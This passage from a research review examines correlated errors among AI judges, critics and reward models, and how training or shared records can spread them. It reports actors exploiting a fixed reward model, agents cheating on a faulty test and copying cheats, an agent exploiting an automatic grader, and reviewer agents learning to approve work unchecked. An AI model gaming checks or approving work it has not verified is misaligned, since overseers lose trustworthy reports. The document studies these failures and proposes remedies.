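Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with one kind of probe and didn't fall with the other. One reason is that two of the families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, it was still lower for cross-family pairs (8.9% versus 9.8%), but the difference was no longer statistically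 significant when the team compared only models of similar size.

Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure how often two particular models make the same mistake than to infer it from their model families.

The benefit is small partly because these probes were wrong about 20% of the time. By the formula, if two models each accepted 5% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement by a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Model family could therefore matter more for stronger models, but a difference in family might not lower their correlation by as much, since stronger models also tend to make more similar errors.

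Other tests give conflicting results on whether models from the same family make more similar mistakes. The small models' numerical estimates were no more alike within families than across them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of those configurations apparently differed only in their prompts, which would help explain the larger gap.

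Very different kinds of models can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The paper counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from the human label. But on most of the datasets with graded ratings, Jev and the language models gave lower scores than people did, so they may all have applied a stricter standard.

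### Finding shared errors without labels

All these measurements require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

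The team defines the consistency floor as the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. This is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, the share in which both accept the false claim. If two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10, the rate of false agreement is 10%. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%.

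The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Two critics that misread the pencil problem would accept the claim that the shop sold 15 pencils from every box and reject the claim that it sold 15 in all. Neither critic contradicts itself or the other, so without the right answer, the check can't distinguish them from two critics that read the problem correctly.

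For the models' own answers, the floor covered 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from models answering "Yes" to everything, and after the team corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. A model that has learned to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, so the check will probably find fewer of the errors that well-trained critics share. The check also requires the claims in each pair to contradict each other, because if both are true, accepting both isn't an error.

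Confidence can help find some of the false claims that both probes accept. The team ranked all the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Among the least certain 10%, about 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. A more accurate probe was even better at finding the errors that weaker probes shared. A detector that read both models' activations did no better than one that read only the more informative model's.

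### How many independent judges are in a panel?

Adding more models has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

If $k$ judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $\bar\phi$ on average, the variance of their mean is $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

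$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models on similar tasks was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure.

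The majority vote of Kohli's nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. A panel with one judge from each family did no better. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

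*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more models, the correlation between each pair's errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But all three could instead be wrong on 25% of questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the others. In both cases, every pair is jointly wrong on 25% of questions.

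Models seem to all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. No vote among the models' answers could have solved any of the 17.

### Do these results apply to critiques?

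At Kohli's average correlation, four judges would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. MultiCritique also has four critics, but it merges their critiques instead of taking a vote, so the final critique can include a flaw that only one critic found. The benefit of pooling is therefore limited by how often every critic misses the same flaw and how often the model that merges the critiques discards a correct point.

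Critiquing a long output also differs from judging a fixed claim, because a critic chooses what to discuss rather than only accepting or rejecting the claim. Two critics can write entirely different, accurate critiques and still both miss the most serious flaw.

The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is closer to this task. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

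The formula for false agreement can also be applied to missed errors instead of accepted claims. The two models missed 62.7% and 57.3% of the errors. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed the same error 36% of the time. They did so 43% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.31, within the range that Gorbett and colleagues found for claims.

The second model's advantage may come as much from its skill at reviewing as from its being a different model. In the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An automatic matcher identified which errors each review had found, mostly from line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked its results by hand.

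Peer reviews show how much critiques overlap when nobody has planted the flaws. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the average overlap, measured as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

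A third review still added an average of 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1 the year before. But Gusev didn't check whether the problems were real, and a false complaint that only one reviewer makes also counts as new. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that language models tended to name the same limitations of cancer research papers, while human experts named different, complementary ones.

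When several critics make the same point, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Keeping only the points that several critics share would also discard the unusual observations that make pooling worthwhile. Checking each point against the output, or testing whether it leads to a better revision, avoids both problems as long as the checker doesn't share the critics' mistake.

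Developers can also choose critics for how well they complement one another. Li, Yu and Li improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges, whose judgments largely duplicated those of others, with judges that individually ranked 15th to 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. Developers could do the same for critics by planting errors in a sample of outputs, recording which errors each critic misses, and choosing the group that together misses the fewest.

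## Can training spread or strengthen shared errors?

Training can strengthen a shared error if it rewards agreement or relies on a fixed judge. Models can also pick up errors without training, by reading each other's outputs. Researchers have found ways to limit each problem, but the remedies with the largest measured effects depended on an answer key or another outside check.

### Rewarding agreement

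One way to train without an answer key is to reward whatever answer most models give. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) do this with Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning, and answer again. The majority answer after the second round becomes the label. In the most successful versions, DPO or a similar algorithm then makes responses that reached this answer more likely and dissenting ones less likely.

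After training, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model working alone rose from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K and from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH. When three copies of it debated, the accuracy of their majority answer on MATH rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. Labels from an answer key weren't clearly better than labels from the consensus. With GRPO, the debating copies reached 48.6% on MATH when trained on true answers and 44.8% when trained on the consensus, but on GSM8K the consensus did slightly better (84.2% compared with 83.2%).

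Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and part of the improvement came from models finishing their answers within that limit. In debates on GSM8K, training reduced the share of the smallest model's responses with no readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%. However, the gains persisted in tests without the limit, so shorter answers don't explain all of the improvement.

The team also compared votes taken before and after debate. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

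| Label and algorithm | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate, GRPO | +24.5 | −22.3 | +4.8 | −13.5 |
| Vote before debate, DPO | +15.9 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +12.9 |
| Vote after debate, DPO | +23.8 | +3.7 | +7.3 | +18.2 |

Rewarding a simple majority vote made two of the four models much worse. Switching from GRPO to DPO removed both losses even with votes from before the debate, so debate isn't the main reason the last row avoids them. In the main experiments, GRPO also lowered Llama-3B's accuracy from 57.3% to 52.4% with labels from after the debate. Debate itself added 1.4 to 7.9 points.

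Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that MACA needs a reasonably competent starting model and could amplify that model's existing biases. MACA trains actors, not critics, but training a critic on the points most critics agree on carries the same risk.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose an actor gives ten answers to the pencil problem. Six are 9, because the actor takes 15 pencils from every box, three are the correct 19, and one is something else. A majority reward gives 1 to each answer of 9 and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so under GRPO each answer of 9 gets an advantage of +0.82 and the other four answers, including the correct ones, get −1.22. If the rewards came from an answer key instead, the correct answers would get +1.53 and all the others −0.65.

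If each round of training doubled the odds of the rewarded answer, the share of 9s would rise from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92% over three rounds. The share of correct answers would fall from 30% to about 6%. The average reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.92, so training would appear to be going well.

Collecting more votes doesn't help when the wrong answer is the more common one. If two answers compete and the actor gives the wrong one 60% of the time, a majority vote of three picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 picks it 98% of the time. When the correct answer is more common, adding votes makes it more likely to win. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

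Two papers report collapses like this. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that among the models they tested without extra preparation, only those specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority rewards. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the same pattern, with a sudden jump in the reward as accuracy on new problems collapsed.

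A reward for matching the majority answer can have high overall accuracy even when that answer is wrong, because it still correctly gives nothing to the many wrong answers outside the majority. In an audit of one small model's training on mathematics, *TRUER* (2026) reports that 82% of the reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers.

### When a majority is a good teacher

Majority rewards often work despite these risks. To explain this, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the whole-batch updates that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same responses. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. In one training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update was expected to make correct answers more likely on 82%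 of those questions.

The pencil example therefore exaggerates the damage from one wrong label. The damage builds up only if wrong labels on many questions push the model in the same direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label and $B$ the number of questions in a batch. Let $\rho_e$ measure how closely the pushes from wrong labels align across questions, and $\rho_g$ how closely the pushes from correct labels do. If individual pushes are about equally strong, the sideways error in the update, relative to the size of the correct update, is

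$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}}$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the batch has 4,096 questions, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for one model. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is 0 and $R$ is 0.06. If the errors align as closely as the correct labels do, $R$ is 0.30, and larger batches barely reduce it.

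In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They measured how closely the direction of each training update matched that of an update based on the answer key, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the match at about 1. Reversing 20% by a shared rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. When the same rule reversed 31%, the match fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

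Majority answers are therefore good training labels when their mistakes are specific to individual questions, but bad ones when the same misreading recurs across many questions or when training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. The mistakes in these mathematics experiments were mostly the harmless, question-specific kind. Labeling errors may do more harm when models are trained to critique, because a judge that prefers long or severe critiques can apply that preference to every label.

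Rahman and colleagues' tests with faulty answer keys fit this explanation. The researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models learned almost as well with 30% of the answers wrong, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models deteriorated once 50% of the answers were wrong.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes withholding the reward when the leading answer has too few votes or too small a lead. This addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives the largest advantages to leading answers with the smallest vote shares. A wrong answer that leads with 20% of the votes gets an advantage of +2.0, compared with +0.82 at 60%. But a threshold strict enough to reject the 60% majority in the pencil example would also discard many correct labels.

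*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an outside tool. This can help even when most answers share an error, as long as the tool doesn't make the same error. The paper also reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key.

### Exploiting a fixed judge

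Wilson and colleagues found that updates from a reward model were almost as well aimed as updates from the answer key, with a match of 0.98. They measured this at the start of training, before the actor could learn what the reward model gets wrong.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score whether an actor's solution is correct, given the question and a reference answer. The reward model was 89.4% accurate on a benchmark of such judgements. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 10,000 mathematics problems.

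At about step 120, the actor's accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. By the end of training, its accuracy on the subset was 29.7%, and its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 54.6% to 29.2%. (The paper gives the final average as 38.9%, which doesn't match its own five scores.) A small Llama model collapsed too, although Hong and colleagues had built the reward model from a Qwen model, so the weakness wasn't specific to one family.

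Two models can also come to share an error this way. Training teaches the actor to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts, even though it didn't start with the judge's mistakes. Giving the reward model the reference answer didn't prevent this.

Cooper prevents the collapse by updating the reward model alongside the actor. Each update applies the ordinary ranking loss to one correct and one wrong solution. With these updates, training rewards stayed around 0.5 and the actor's accuracy on the MATH subset reached 58.1%.

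The updates relied on reference answers, which a rule-based checker compared with the actor's answers to find a correct solution. A language model then rewrote that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that it was wrong. In a separate test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of all right answers.

Using the checker alone as the reward worked almost as well as Cooper, with the actor averaging 57.5% compared with 58.0%. Updating the judge prevented the collapse, but the answer key provided most of the benefit without any judge.

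The reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates, about the same as that of the fixed version that the actor learned to exploit. Benchmark accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model trained against a judge will learn to exploit it.

Updating a judge is riskier without an answer key. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that judges and the models they train often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. The automatic labels in DeepSeekMath-V2 carry this risk because the verifier helps produce its own training data.

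### Errors that pass between models

MACA, the majority-reward experiments and Cooper all update model weights. Other studies keep the weights fixed and observe how models affect one another.

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models on three sets of questions. They took a majority vote on the models' independent answers, then another after two rounds of discussion. The second vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came when one Llama model discussed general-knowledge questions with two weaker Mistral models. But discussion helped six of the ten groups on GSM8K. Many of the differences were no larger than the uncertainty in the scores, typically about two points.

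Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably reduce changes from correct to incorrect answers and often increased them.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent wrote a program that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that honest code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test, but agents could report the fault instead.

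Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, the record still showed agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in it cheated anyway.

The cheating didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When new agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

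Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, but cheats can also start spontaneously. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37, one agent found an exploit in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

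This is rule-breaking rather than a mistaken belief, so it isn't direct evidence about how factual errors spread. But it does show that a critic can correctly reject an output without stopping other models from copying it. If developers later train models on the copied work, the rejected output's temporary influence could become lasting.

### When approving work pays better than checking it

Models that review one another's work can also learn to stop checking. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that each solve a task and review the other's work over ten episodes. Each agent should accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. In the main test, the messages are too short to carry the log, so the agents should always reject the work.

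After each verdict, the agents learn whether it matched the truth, and a match earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence earns an average of $10p$, while rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. Accepting therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. In this test, $p$ was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned about 1.3.

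The agents learn from accurate feedback to ignore the rule. They remember that following the rule led to a wrong verdict, and many write themselves notes that relax it. Agents running Qwen3.6-27B with its original weights never accepted work without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted each other's work without evidence in 65.0% of all episodes.

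Penalising the approval of bad work is a fragile solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra $\lambda$. Accepting without evidence still pays better unless

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when $p = 0.87$ and 36 when $p = 0.95$. The incentive to approve the actor's work without checking grows as the actor improves. A critic that can find errors itself does better by rejecting the answers in which it finds one, but it has the same incentive to approve whenever it is unsure.

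Luo and colleagues instead reward verdicts according to the evidence available:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, wrong work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

They trained Qwen3.6-27B with this reward on 192 interactions, and also rewarded it for solving its own tasks so that it wouldn't get worse at them. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and individual approvals without evidence fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. The agents solved about as many tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent still accepted without evidence in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

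The method did much less to improve the agents' ability to judge work. Approvals of wrong work fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of all verdicts, but most of that drop came from the setting where the agents had to reject everything. Where they could send the log, the reported figures imply that the rate fell only from about 9% to 7.5%. A simple text comparison determines whether the log arrived, but the reward for judging correctly still depends on an answer key.

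### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key instead of majority vote | Accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority rewards (Wilson and colleagues) | Needs answers that a program can check |
| Refreshed judge | Average accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 29.2% for a fixed judge (Hong and colleagues) | The updates needed an answer key |
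| Evidence requirement | Approvals without evidence fell from 72.5% to 5.5% (Luo and colleagues) | Much smaller effect on judging work when the log is available |
| Independent answers | More accurate than discussion in 21 of 30 comparisons (Wynn and colleagues) | Leaves errors that the models already share |
| Warning from an honest agent | Cheating fell from 54 to 18 of 84 agents (Vaid) | Most agents still cheated if the record had accepted the cheat |

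These effects come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Using an answer key has the broadest support, since it gives a better reward than a majority vote and makes it safe to refresh a judge, but many tasks don't have an answer key.

Keeping critiques independent is easy, and training can require evidence wherever a program can check it, as RLAC's validator does for code. Neither remedy removes a misconception that all the models share. Debate could expose one in principle, but critics trained through debate often learned to bluff.

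People could look for such misconceptions by spot-checking the training labels, but none of these studies measured how well that works. If 2% of the labels contain the same error, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. CriticGPT's contractors took fifty minutes to write a critique, and at that rate 150 checks would take 125 hours. If people notice the error only half the time, they would need about 300 checks for the same chance of finding it.

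One error also doesn't establish a pattern, so checkers would have to look for similar errors in other outputs. They would probably learn most from outputs that every critic approved, because outputs that critics disagree on already attract attention.

### Has anyone measured this in a critic?

None of the studies covered here directly measured whether training on multi-agent feedback amplifies a critic's errors. MultiCritique comes close, since GPT-4 graded its critic lower when the team trained the critic without the revision filter. But that result doesn't show whether the critic learned its teachers' mistakes or learned less because the data was noisy.

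PROVE includes a trained reviewer, but the training was designed to remove a bad habit. PROVE's main experiments don't include a reviewer trained on the original reward of 10 points per correct verdict. The incentive suggests that such training would make the habit worse, but the main experiments don't test this.

A direct test would need outputs with known flaws and a record of which flaws the critic's teachers miss. Researchers could then measure how many of the missed and caught flaws the critic finds before and after training. Suppose the teachers catch most of the flaws, and the critic initially finds 40% of the ones they catch and 40% of the ones they miss. If training raises its detection rate to 60% for the flaws they catch but lowers it to 25% for the flaws they miss, the critic has improved overall while learning to overlook the flaws its teachers overlook. Training a second critic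 on the same outputs with an answer key would show whether the teachers' feedback caused the decline.
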